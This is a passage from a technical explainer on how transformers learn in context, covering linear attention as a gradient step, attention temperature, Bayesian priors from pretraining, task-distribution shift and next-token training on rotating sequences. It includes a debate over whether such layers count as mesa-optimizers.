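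The match is looser for transformers with softmax attention or MLPs. Their cosine similarity is below 1, sometimes only slightly, whereas it equals 1 for a single linear layer. According to *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the results mostly hold with softmax, which is approximately linear when the scores are small. Blaine is stricter and takes a similarity below 1 to mean a different algorithm. Both can be right, because a model's algorithm may be close to gradient descent on the training distribution and differ from it elsewhere.

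Liu and colleagues demonstrate this problem for another proposed algorithm, Bayesian inference, which combines the prompt with knowledge of how often each task occurs. They trained transformers to predict both the output and its variance. On prompts from the training distribution, the models came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss. When the tasks changed, the models did not necessarily give the answers that Bayesian inference would, although other researchers had concluded from such near-optimal results that transformers perform Bayesian inference. Any model trained well enough on this loss comes close to the optimum, so near-optimal predictions reveal little about how the model computes them.

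### Correcting the scale with attention temperature

A uniform rescaling multiplies the prediction by a known factor, so one could divide by that factor when using the model. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that softmax attention already has a suitable control, the attention temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores before the softmax. A higher $\tau$ makes the weights more even. They analyze an approximation to softmax attention in which the learned part of the prediction is proportional to $1/\tau$.

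For a model trained on inputs of variance 1 with $\tau=1$, they derive the temperature that minimizes the error when the prompt's inputs have variance $a$ in every direction:

$$\tau_{\text{opt}}\approx a+\frac1l\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+ad\right).$$

Here $l$ is the prompt length, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $b$ is the variance of the task weights. On long prompts only $a$ remains, so the best temperature for inputs multiplied by $c$ is $c^2$, which cancels the error in the table above. On short prompts the extra terms shrink the prediction further, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

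The user must still find out how much the inputs have changed. Demir and Doğan suggest estimating the temperature from the attention scores. The mean square of the scores between different positions grows as $a^2$, and the mean score of a position with itself grows as $a$, so their ratio is proportional to $a$. In their simulations, choosing the best temperature brought the simplified model's error back near the Bayes-optimal level after the input covariance changed.

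Adjusting the temperature $\tau$ cannot correct every shift. In the example with the two correlated inputs, the best temperature is about 1.78, which lowers the error from 64% to 8% of the signal. The remaining error occurs because the layer combines the inputs in the wrong proportions, and dividing the prediction by $\tau$ doesn't change those proportions.

Demir and Doğan also tested Llama2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on science questions. They put examples with wrong but relevant answers in the prompt, and found that a well-chosen temperature increased the share of exactly correct answers. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples, as the theory predicts for noise. This supports the part of the formula about noisy labels but doesn't test the $c^2$ correction, because the experiment didn't rescale anything comparable to regression inputs.

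### Whether the layer is an optimizer

When von Oswald and colleagues' results appeared, the AI safety researcher davidad called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", in a comment quoted in the LessWrong summary. Under the strict definition, a mesa-optimizer must explicitly represent an objective internally.

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the layer has no such objective. On this view, the layer performs an operation that coincides with a gradient step on squared error, but it has no general procedure for gradient descent that it applies to squared error. Nostalgebraist argued that calling the layer an optimizer is vacuous unless it has such a procedure, since any program maximizes some function.

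We can illustrate the objection by trying to give the layer a different loss, the absolute error. A gradient step from zero on this loss needs the average of $\text{sign}(y_i)\,x_i$ instead of the average of $y_ix_i$. Linear attention cannot compute the sign of a label, so no choice of its weights gives this step. Squared error comes from the layer being linear in the labels, so it cannot be replaced the way a loss function in a training program can. Blaine makes a related point about the experiments. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it is not very surprising that a trained linear layer ends up performing it.

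Defenders of the term replied that the ability to switch objectives comes in degrees. A transformer could contain a circuit that takes gradient steps on any of three losses, depending on the prompt. Or a single weight could select the loss, so that someone could redirect the circuit by editing that weight. It is unclear how much of a circuit one can change before it counts as a different circuit, and therefore where optimization begins.

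Another objection in the discussion was that the layer may not be relevant to many of the worries about mesa-optimizers. Those worries concern systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, and fitting a line to a prompt involves no such choice. The reply was that gradient descent on a network's weights involves none either, yet people still call it an optimizer. Replying this way justifies calling the layer an optimizer, but it also means conceding that we can learn little about agents from it.

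Under the strict definition, the objection seems right for a single layer. The layer computes one weighted sum without comparing alternatives, and only the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ in its weights reflects an objective. The looser notion of an as-if objective fits the layer better, because squared error with a fixed covariance is simple and predicts what the layer does on new inputs, including the $c^2$ error. It predicts nothing beyond the layer's own formula, but it shows where the layer's computation departs from least squares.

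### What this implies about language models

The layer became famous largely because it suggested an explanation of how language models learn from prompts. Blaine began the critique hoping for such an explanation but lists several reasons why the regression results don't supply one. A regression prompt contains all the data needed to answer the question, and the layer was trained on this kind of question. When a prompt instead lists the capitals of three countries and asks for a fourth, the model has already learned the answer in training, and the examples mainly indicate that it should give a capital rather than, say, another question. To solve this by gradient descent, a model would first have to turn it into a mathematical problem with a loss, and the regression results don't describe that step.

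von Oswald accepted in the discussion that the claim to understand the mechanism covers only attention-only transformers on the simple problems in the paper.

More direct evidence came from experiments on a GPT language model in Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. The paper rewrites the attention formula so that the contribution of the prompt's examples looks like a gradient update, then compares in-context learning with finetuning, which changes the weights by ordinary gradient descent. Blaine argues that the rewriting is only a matter of definition, since it works for any linear attention layer, whatever that layer does. The paper also made the finetuning resemble in-context learning by using one step per example, keeping the examples in the same order and updating only the key and value weights. Some of the similarities it reports follow from these choices.

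The paper found that the changes caused by the prompt resembled the finetuning updates more than they resembled random changes, a result that was not built in. But the prompt and the finetuning both improve the model, while random changes usually make it worse, and any two changes that improve a model may have something in common. The attention patterns of the two methods reached a similarity of at most 0.687, whereas identical linear algorithms would give 1.

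A commenter on Blaine's post offered different evidence. Researchers can train a small linear classifier on each layer's activations in a language model to read off the model's current prediction of the next token, and these predictions improve from layer to layer. That could mean the model starts with a prediction and refines it step by step, as gradient descent would. Blaine replied that predictions would improve with depth in almost any network, because later layers compute more useful features. A better test is whether a classifier trained on one layer also works on the others, which would show that the layers update a prediction in a common format. Classifiers do transfer fairly well, but less so between layers that are further apart. Blaine and the commenter agreed that this evidence is only suggestive.

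Some apparent in-context learning may not involve fitting. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites work by Bordt and colleagues on language models that make predictions from tables of data after seeing only a few examples. Some of the models' strong results cannot be distinguished from memorization of the benchmark. A model that recalls the answers from training doesn't need to minimize any loss on the prompt, and the $c^2$ formula cannot predict how changing the scale of the inputs would affect it.

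## Case 4: a preference for familiar tasks learned in pretraining

The attention layer in Case 3 shrinks its predictions toward zero because this lowers the outer loss on its training prompts. The best amount of shrinkage also depends on the tasks in those prompts. If most relations in pretraining had small slopes, a small slope is a good guess for the next prompt, so a model that favors small slopes gets a lower loss. This preference stays in the weights when the tasks change, so the inner objective diverges from the outer loss even though the input distribution stays the same.

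### Averaging over the pretraining tasks

Consider all the training prompts that contain the same examples $D$ and the same new input $x$. Different tasks may have produced them, so their correct answers differ, and the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those answers. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use this fact to identify the best possible in-context predictor. For a list of tasks $\theta$ with correct answers $f_\theta(x)$, it is

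$$\hat y(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,f_\theta(x),\qquad P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta).$$

The prior $\pi(\theta)$ is how common the task was in pretraining, and the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is how probable the examples in the prompt are under that task. Their product, rescaled to sum to one across tasks, is the posterior. If 90% of pretraining tasks had slope 1, the rest had slope 2, and the examples fit both equally well, the ideal prediction is $1.1x$.

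For linear tasks, the ideal predictor is a form of penalized least squares. Let $y_i=w^\top x_i$ plus independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the pretraining weights $w$ be normal with mean zero and covariance $C$. The posterior is then normal too, so its mean is also its peak. Taking the logarithm of prior times likelihood and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ shows that the peak minimizes

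$$L_{\text{in}}(\varphi)=\sum_i(y_i-\varphi^\top x_i)^2+\sigma^2\,\varphi^\top C^{-1}\varphi .$$

If $C=\tau^2I$, this is the ridge regression from the opening section with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. In general, the penalty is weak in directions where the pretraining tasks varied a lot and strong where they varied little. A user's prompt determines the first term of this objective but not the penalty.

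### A number measured several times

The simplest linear task is to estimate a number from $k$ readings, each with independent noise of variance 1. In this invented example, the numbers in pretraining have mean 0 and variance 0.1. The penalty is then $10\varphi^2$, and the ideal estimate is the average reading times $k/(k+10)$, which is the same as adding ten readings of zero before averaging. On familiar tasks with $k=10$, this estimate has a mean squared error of 0.05, half that of the plain average.

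Now let the numbers have variance 10 instead. The shrinkage leaves out a share $10/(k+10)$ of each number, so the mean squared error is

$$10\left(\frac{10}{k+10}\right)^2+\frac{k}{(k+10)^2}=\frac{1000+k}{(k+10)^2}.$$

A model pretrained on the new tasks would achieve $1/(k+0.1)$, which is the best possible.

| Readings | Average multiplied by | Mean squared error | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
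| 1 | 0.09 | 8.27 | 0.909 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 0.0990 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.0909 | 0.00999 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00196 | 0.00100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 1.1 |

The ratio peaks at ten readings, where the readings and the penalty have equal weight. With one reading, the error is larger, but the ratio is smaller because even the best estimator is quite uncertain.

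Pretraining on tasks that are too varied does much less damage than pretraining on tasks that are too similar, which can make the model reject correct evidence. A model pretrained on numbers with variance 10 hardly shrinks its estimates at all, so on numbers with variance 0.1 it performs about as well as the plain average. It loses some of the benefit of a good prior, and at ten readings its error is about twice the best possible.

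### Why long prompts shrink the gap

The logarithm of the posterior is $\log\pi(\theta)$ plus one term for each example. As the prompt gets longer, the prior term stays the same while the total from the examples keeps growing. In the example with the readings, the excess error over the best estimator is about $980/k^2$ for large $k$. The best possible error falls only as $1/k$, so the excess becomes negligible by comparison.

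Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a much more general result. They measure how far the tasks favored by the posterior are from the true task $\theta^*$, using a divergence between the data distributions that the tasks produce. After $k$ examples, its expected value is at most

$$\frac{c}{k}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

for a constant $c$, plus terms of order $(\log k)/k$ in which the prior plays no important part. Here $\pi$ is a density over a continuous range of tasks. The theorem needs some regularity in how the data depend on the task, but it allows the examples in a prompt to depend on one another. It describes the ideal predictor, so it applies to a trained model only insofar as training has come close to that ideal.

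Because of the logarithm, the shape of the prior far from its center matters a lot. For the number 3 in the example above, $\log 1/\pi(3)$ is about 45 under the normal prior with variance 0.1. Under a Student-$t$ prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 8. The $t$ distribution has heavier tails, meaning it gives extreme values more probability.

Azizian and Hasan tested this by training transformers on linear regression with prompts of 64 examples. They drew the pretraining tasks from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then tested the models on tasks whose average they had shifted away from zero. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed distributions did for large ones. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost this advantage. A second theorem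 in the paper suggests that this is because a model needs more tasks to learn from a heavy-tailed distribution, since a small sample represents its extremes poorly.

Long prompts may not help if the prior rules out the true task. If every number in pretraining lay between $-1$ and 1 and the true number is 3, the ideal estimate approaches 1 (the pseudo-true parameter, in the terms of Case 2) as readings accumulate, and its squared error approaches 4. Azizian and Hasan extend their theorem to such tasks and find that the error no longer vanishes.

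The same thing can happen when pretraining repeats a short list of tasks. The ideal predictor for that list settles on whichever listed task fits best, even if the tasks were drawn from a much wider distribution. Training on more tasks brings a model closer to the ideal predictor for the wider distribution. Azizian and Hasan cite earlier regression experiments in which this took thousands of tasks for prompts of 16 or 64 examples.

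A model's architecture can also cause an error that longer prompts don't remove. In *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025) discuss a softmax attention layer that learns an unknown polynomial of one weighted sum of the inputs. The layer extracts a useful power of that sum but mixes in higher powers, and this bias remains however many examples the prompt contains. They instead update some of the weights on the prompt's examples before predicting, and prove that the error of this method approaches the noise level as the prompt and the network grow.

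### How close trained transformers come to the ideal

Wakayama and Suzuki split the prediction error of any model into two parts. The posterior variance is the error of the ideal predictor, which pretraining cannot reduce. The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the ideal predictor's. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap that falls as pretraining uses more and longer prompts. The bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, and that small changes to the examples cause only small changes in the ideal prediction.

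They also study pretraining on a mixture of task types, such as linear and polynomial regression. Under the assumption that each new example on average provides evidence against every wrong type, the error from not knowing the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. How rare the type was in pretraining has little effect. If a type's share is $a$ and each example provides evidence of strength $\delta$, the relevant term in their bound is proportional to

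$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,e^{-\delta k/2}.$$

Reducing the share from 50% to 1% multiplies this term by 99, but with $\delta=1$ about nine more examples cancel the increase. Learning the parameters within a type usually takes many more examples. In the readings example, which has only one type, the error on familiar tasks falls no faster than $1/k$.

The experiments used a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture and a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks for which the ideal prediction has an exact formula. The Bayes gap generally shrank as the number of prompts or their length increased. A curve based mainly on the product of the two accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, against 3% or less for curves based on either one alone, although the product curve had an extra adjustable parameter. With enough pretraining, the transformer's error stayed close to the ideal predictor's and,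 after a few examples, approached that of a predictor told the task type. In a harder mixture of three types, more noise slowed identification of the task type, but the pattern was the same.

These results all concern test tasks from the pretraining mixture. The paper's theorem about distribution shift allows the input distribution to change but assumes the task distribution stays fixed, so it doesn't cover the change from variance 0.1 to variance 10. The table above describes the ideal predictor and might not describe a trained transformer, because the transformers in Case 3 were nearly optimal on familiar tasks but did not necessarily give Bayesian answers on unfamiliar ones.

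### A layer whose shrinkage is fixed

A single layer of linear attention cannot match the ideal predictor as prompts get longer, because its weights fix the amount of shrinkage. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculated the resulting error under task shift. They study a slightly simplified version of the layer in Case 3. The inputs have equal variance in all $d$ directions in training and at test time, so the input rescaling in Case 3 does not occur.

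Each pretraining prompt has $\ell$ examples of a linear relation with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Its task comes from a finite list, which the researchers draw from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$. Test tasks are new and have covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. Letey and colleagues choose the layer's weights to minimize the squared error on a finite set of prompts, then derive the test error for large $d$. In this limit, the prompt length and the number of distinct tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of prompts grows in proportion to $d^2$. The result is

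$$e = e_{\text{scalar}}+e_{\text{misalign}},\qquad e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\big).$$

The term $e_{\text{scalar}}$ depends on the test tasks only through their average variance. The misalignment term also depends on the directions in which they vary. With more than $d^2$ pretraining prompts, the matrix $\mathcal K$ is

$$\mathcal K = q\,F(s)-s^2F'(s),\qquad s=\frac d\ell\,\big(\sigma^2+\bar c\big),$$

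where $\bar c$ is the average variance of the pretraining tasks per direction. $F(s)$ is the large-$d$ equivalent of $(R+sI)^{-1}$, with $R$ the covariance of the tasks actually on the list, and $F'$ is its derivative. The number $q$ reflects the noise in the layer's weights that comes from fitting them to a limited set of prompts.

The quantity $s$ is the error variance of a raw estimate of the task computed from a prompt of the training length. In a direction where the listed tasks have variance $r$, the trained layer multiplies this raw estimate by about $r/(r+s)$. The factor $k/(k+10)$ in the readings example has the same form, with $r=0.1$ and $s=1/k$. If the listed tasks do not vary in some direction, then $r=0$ and the layer's predictions do not depend on that direction.

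With unlimited prompts and tasks, and with training and test tasks varying along the same axes, the misalignment error simplifies to the average over those axes of

$$c_{\text{test}}\left(\frac{s}{c_{\text{train}}+s}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose that pretraining tasks have variance 1.9 in half the directions and 0.1 in the other half. Prompts have twice as many examples as dimensions, and the noise variance is 0.01, so $s=0.505$. The misalignment error is 8% of the signal if the test tasks match the pretraining tasks, but 70% if the test tasks have the same average variance and vary only in the directions where the pretraining variance was 0.1.

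Longer test prompts do not reduce this error, because their length appears only in $e_{\text{scalar}}$. In the readings example, a model that learned to halve the average of ten readings, and still halves it at 1,000 readings, has an error of about 2.5 on the tasks with variance 10. The ideal predictor with the same prior has an error of 0.002 at that length.

Letey and colleagues found that the formula agreed with simulations in 120 dimensions. In the simulations, adding distinct pretraining tasks steadily reduced error when the test tasks were well aligned with pretraining, but could increase it when the test tasks lay in directions that were weak in pretraining. The formula partly explains this increase. With a fixed number of prompts, a larger set of tasks is harder to fit, which increases $q$, and the resulting noise does the most harm in the weak directions.

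They then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs on 20-dimensional regression and tested it on tasks with many covariances. The misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors. This is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters beyond linear attention. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, and the much simpler measure $\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$ reached 0.96.

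In this model, pretraining on the test distribution is best when pretraining data is unlimited and prompt lengths are equal, because training then minimizes the test error itself. With few distinct tasks, a different pretraining distribution can do better. Letey and colleagues calculated the error for task distributions whose variance falls off as a power of the direction's rank, and found that a steeper fall in pretraining than at test time could lower the test error. The layer then learns a few important directions well instead of many poorly. Making the fall too steep raised the error again, and the advantage shrank as the number of distinct tasks grew.

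### Bounds based on the distance between task distributions

For models too complicated for an exact formula, one can try to bound the damage from a task shift. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, prove a bound that grows with the distance between the pretraining tasks $P$ and the test tasks $Q$:

$$|R_P(f)-R_Q(f)|\;\le\;C\;\mathbb W_1(P,Q),$$

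where $R$ is the expected loss of a fixed model $f$. To compute the distance $\mathbb W_1$, pair pretraining tasks with test tasks as cheaply as possible, where the cost of a pair is how far one must move the data of one task to turn them into the data of the other. The constant $C$ is larger if the loss or the model's predictions can change steeply. The theorem requires inputs and outputs to stay within a bounded region. It treats the model as having complete information about the task, and Liu, Xie and colleagues extend it to prompts with few examples.

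The bound guarantees that a small shift does limited harm to a model with smooth predictions, but it is little help in estimating how much harm a given shift does. In the readings example, if we ignore the requirement that the data be bounded, the distance between the two task distributions is about 2.3 regardless of the number of readings, yet the ideal predictor's excess error nearly disappears on long prompts.

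The distance is also the same in both directions, but the error rises in only one. At ten readings, moving from variance 0.1 to variance 10 raises the error of the model pretrained on the narrow tasks from 0.05 to 2.53. The reverse move barely changes the error of the model pretrained on the wide tasks, from 0.099 to 0.098.

### Wrongly assuming independent noise

The inner objective also assumes that errors are independent, because it adds up squared errors with equal weights. In real measurements, errors often persist from one reading to the next. Suppose each reading's error is $\rho$ times the previous error plus fresh noise, scaled so that each error has variance 1, and the model must predict the next reading. A model that assumes independent noise predicts the average of the readings so far. Over a long series this average still converges to the true number, and the prediction has a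 mean squared error of 1. The best forecast adds $\rho$ times the latest error to the average, which reduces the mean squared error to $1-\rho^2$.

At $\rho=0.95$ the first model's error is about ten times the second's, and a longer prompt does not eliminate the difference. A wrong prior enters the objective once, so its effect fades as examples accumulate, but a wrong assumption about noise affects how the model uses every example.

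Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, analyze a harder version in which the measured quantity changes over time. They compare a selective state-space model, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state by rules that depend on the input, with a predictor that minimizes squared error over the prompt as if the noise were independent. They state that both have an excess error proportional to $1/k$, but that the constant for the second predictor grows like $1/(1-\rho^2)$ as $\rho$ approaches 1.

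The theorem assumes that the data come from a linear system with normal noise and that training reaches a global optimum. It represents the transformer as a penalized average of the whole prompt, which is a poor substitute when the quantity moves, because old readings soon contain almost no information about its current value. The average's excess error then levels off instead of falling as $1/k$. In the brief proof, the state-space model's uncertainty about the current value also shrinks as $1/k$, but even an ideal filter remains uncertain about a value that keeps changing. The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ does hold in the simpler example above, as the ratio of the two errors on long prompts.

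In Zhang and Xing's experiments, a small state-space model came close to the ideal error on data from such linear systems, while a linear transformer of similar size leveled off at a higher error. The transformer had no positional encodings, which limited how much it could favor recent readings. In a second experiment, on artificial text with hidden topics that changed over time, the transformer had positional encodings but only one attention layer. Its accuracy peaked and then declined as the prompt grew longer, while a small version of Mamba, a selective state-space model, stayed accurate beyond 200 characters.

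## Case 5: next-token training that takes one step toward least squares

Most prompts in Cases 3 and 4 paired each example input with its output. Language models instead learn by next-token prediction, predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) works out what one layer of linear attention learns from such training on very simple sequences. The layer's inner objective has the right minimizer, but the layer takes only one gradient step toward it. With normally distributed starting values, its predictions average one fifth of the correct value.

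### The sequences and the layer

Each sequence begins with a random vector $x_1$ of $d$ coordinates. Every later vector is $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, with no noise, where $W$ multiplies each coordinate by its own complex number of absolute value 1. Each coordinate therefore keeps its size and rotates by its own fixed angle at every step. The angles are random and differ between sequences, so the layer has to estimate them from the prompt.

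At each position, the layer receives the current vector together with the previous one. Neighboring vectors then serve as regression examples, with $x_i$ as the input and $x_{i+1}$ as the output. The outer loss is the squared error of the predicted next vector, added up over positions. The inner objective at position $t$ is the squared error of a linear predictor $V$ on the pairs so far,

$$L_t(V)=\frac{1}{2(t-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert x_{i+1}-Vx_i\rVert^2 .$$

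By the construction in Case 3, a layer with suitable weights takes one gradient step on this objective from $V=0$. With step size $\eta$, it predicts

$$\hat y_t=\frac{\eta}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^*\,x_t = W\left(\frac{\eta}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^*\right)x_t,$$

where the star denotes the transpose with complex conjugates.

Zheng and colleagues prove that training produces exactly this layer if the distribution of the starting vector meets two requirements. First, any product of powers of up to four different coordinates must have mean zero whenever one of those coordinates appears only to the first power. Second, certain fourth- and sixth-order moments must be finite and the same for every coordinate. Drawing the coordinates independently from a single normal distribution with mean zero meets both requirements.

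The proof also assumes that the two blocks of weights that matter start as multiples of the identity matrix and that the others start at zero. The condition on $x_1$ then keeps the gradient of all other weights at zero, so training changes only two numbers. Their product is the step size, which converges to

$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^6]+\dfrac{\kappa}{T-2}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1}} .$$

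Here $s$ is one coordinate of $x_1$, $T$ is the length of the training sequences, and $\kappa$ is the sum, over the other coordinates $r$, of the mean of $s^2r^4$. The second term in the denominator approaches zero as $T$ grows, which leaves the ratio of the fourth moment of $s$ to the sixth.

### Where the one fifth comes from

A short calculation explains the ratio. Consider a hand of length $|s|$ in a long prompt. The average of $x_ix_i^*$ has $s^2$ in this hand's diagonal entry, because the length never changes. The off-diagonal entries average out, because different hands turn at different speeds. The prediction for this hand is therefore $\eta s^2$ times the correct value, and the expected outer loss per coordinate is

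$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^2(\eta s^2-1)^2\big]=\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^6]-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]+\mathbb{E}[s^2],$$

which is lowest at $\eta=\mathbb{E}[s^4]/\mathbb{E}[s^6]$.

If $s$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, its fourth moment is $3\sigma^4$ and its sixth is $15\sigma^6$, so $\eta=1/(5\sigma^2)$. The average ratio of prediction to truth is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]=1/5$ at any prompt length. On short prompts, the off-diagonal terms add errors with mean zero over the random angles.

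The average hides a wide spread, because the ratio depends on the hand's length.

| Length of hand, in units of $\sigma$ | Prediction divided by correct value | Squared error / signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 2.24 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

About 97% of hands are shorter than $2.24\sigma$, so the layer underestimates nearly all of them. Its total squared error is 40% of the signal. Multiplying the step size by five would make the average ratio 1, but it would raise the squared error to ten times the signal, because the layer would greatly overestimate the few long hands. Training therefore found the best step size for the outer loss.

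The loss has the same formula as in Case 3, where the input variance $v$ differed between prompts, but with $s^2$ in place of $v$. An ordinary regression prompt averages over many fresh draws of the inputs, whereas a sequence of turning hands contains only one draw of the lengths. Each sequence therefore has its own input covariance, which does not get closer to the average across sequences as the sequence gets longer.

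### Stopping after one step

The inner objective does not cause the layer's errors. The true $W$ fits every pair exactly, so its inner loss is zero. Once a prompt has $d$ pairs with linearly independent inputs, no other matrix has zero loss, so a layer that fully minimized the objective would make no further errors.

One gradient step of a given size reaches the minimum only for hands of one length. The inner objective curves more steeply in the directions of longer hands, and for a hand of length $s$, a step of size $\eta$ covers a share $\eta s^2$ of the distance from zero to the minimum. Reaching the minimum therefore takes a step size of $1/\sigma^2$ for a hand of length $\sigma$, and a quarter of that for a hand of length $2\sigma$. As in Case 3, one could also say that the layer fully minimizes a different objective, whose curvature is $5\sigma^2$ in every direction. The one-step description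 is more useful here because it suggests taking more steps as a remedy.

The same argument indicates which starting values the layer can handle. Zheng and colleagues show that, under their first condition, its predictions converge to the truth on long sequences if and only if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^6]}\cdot\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^*\,x_t\;\to\;x_t$$

for every starting vector and every $W$. Common distributions such as the normal fail this test. Their example of one that passes is a sparse vector with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $c$ or $-c$, where all $2d$ possibilities are equally likely. The learned step size is then $1/c^2$, so $\eta s^2=1$. No other coordinate interferes, and the prediction is exact from the second vector onward.

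The same can happen without sparsity. Suppose every coordinate starts at $c$ or $-c$, chosen by independent coin flips. The step size again approaches $1/c^2$, and on long sequences the predictions become exact unless two hands turn by the same angle, which has probability zero. Both cases work because all nonzero hands have the same length, so one step size suits them all.

Even then, training fixes the step size, so sequences with hands of a different length bring back the rescaling error of Case 3.

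### Simulations, and a start that breaks the pattern

To check the theorems, Zheng and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 sequences of length 100 in dimension 5 and tested it on another 10,000. With normal starting values, the step size converged to about $1/(5\sigma^2)$ for all three values of $\sigma$ they tried (the exact formula gives $0.192/\sigma^2$ at this length), and the predictions averaged one fifth of the true values. With sparse starting values, the step size converged to $1/c^2$ and the predictions converged to the true values.

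In experiments with random initial weights, which the theorem does not cover, training still led to diagonal matrices, but with different step sizes for different coordinates. The test results were the same as before, so the one-fifth result does not seem to depend on the special initialization.

The choice of starting vector matters more. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied similar sequences that always begin with a vector of ones. They required the relevant blocks of weights to be multiples of the identity and found that one gradient step is then optimal. Their layer adds up the pairs without dividing by their number, so the curvature of its inner objective grows along the sequence. For long training sequences of length $T_{\max}$, the best step size is about $3/(2T_{\max})$. Having a single step size again forces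 a compromise, so the prediction is correct about two thirds of the way through a sequence and 50% too large at the end.

Zheng and colleagues show that the imposed structure is necessary for this result. A vector of ones violates their condition, since products of its coordinates never average to zero. If training can change the off-diagonal weights, their gradients are not zero, and the layer does not end up performing plain gradient descent. In the simulation, the two important blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals. This resembles preconditioned gradient descent, which they conjecture the layer performs, but they did not prove what the layer converges to.

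### What more layers do

An idealized calculation indicates how much extra gradient steps would help. It gives the smallest possible error for a model that takes several steps on a long sequence with normal starting values, using the best step size for each step.

| Gradient steps | Squared error / signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 10 | 3.5% |

Progress is slow because the objective is nearly flat in the directions of short hands, and steps large enough to make faster progress there would overshoot in the directions of long hands.

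Stacking attention layers doesn't produce exactly these steps. In next-token prediction, each position may use only earlier positions. The corrections that one layer makes at different positions therefore come from different amounts of data, and the next layer inherits the inconsistency. In von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, the same group that had studied regression prompts describes an alternative. The early layers transform the current vector $s_t$ into an approximation of

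$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}s_t,$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the past vectors and $1/\lambda$ is a small penalty. One gradient step then gives approximately the ridge regression prediction, and the approximation improves with depth. For the turning hands, this transformation would divide each coordinate by roughly a multiple of $s^2$, which removes the factor behind the one-fifth result.

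Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether trained models do anything like this by training them to predict sequences from linear systems with more general matrices. A single layer of linear attention matched one gradient step almost perfectly once they let the step start from learned values instead of zero.

Models with six layers took more work to interpret. Their trained weights had a regular pattern, and a formula with 16 numbers per layer and head reproduced the models' performance, although each head had 3,200 weights. Mixing the trained weights with the formula's barely changed the loss. This is good evidence that the formula captures the computation, but the formula was too convoluted to show which algorithm it implements.

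They therefore turned to linear probes, which are linear models that try to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. They probed for the next vector and for the transformed input above. Both kinds of probe became more accurate in later layers and with longer context. By Blaine's argument in Case 3, the first result is weak evidence. The second is more specific, because a network has no obvious reason to compute the transformed input unless it uses something like this algorithm.

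A model with $k$ layers had almost the same loss as $k$ steps of the proposed algorithm, which was tuned to predict well, not to imitate the model. A six-layer model had slightly higher error than a layer designed to solve least squares exactly.

Similar results held for standard transformers with softmax attention and MLPs, which received only one vector per position. The first layer learned to copy the previous vector into the current position, forming the pairs that the inner objective requires. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any one of the later softmax layers with a linear one reduced performance only slightly.

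### Regression prompts after next-token training

The copying that makes next-token prediction work can also put the wrong examples into the inner objective. von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and outputs alternate ($x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$). The models improved as the prompt grew, but did worse than proper regression. They had learned to pair every item with the next one, so they treated $y_1$ as an input whose output was $x_2$, although the two are unrelated.

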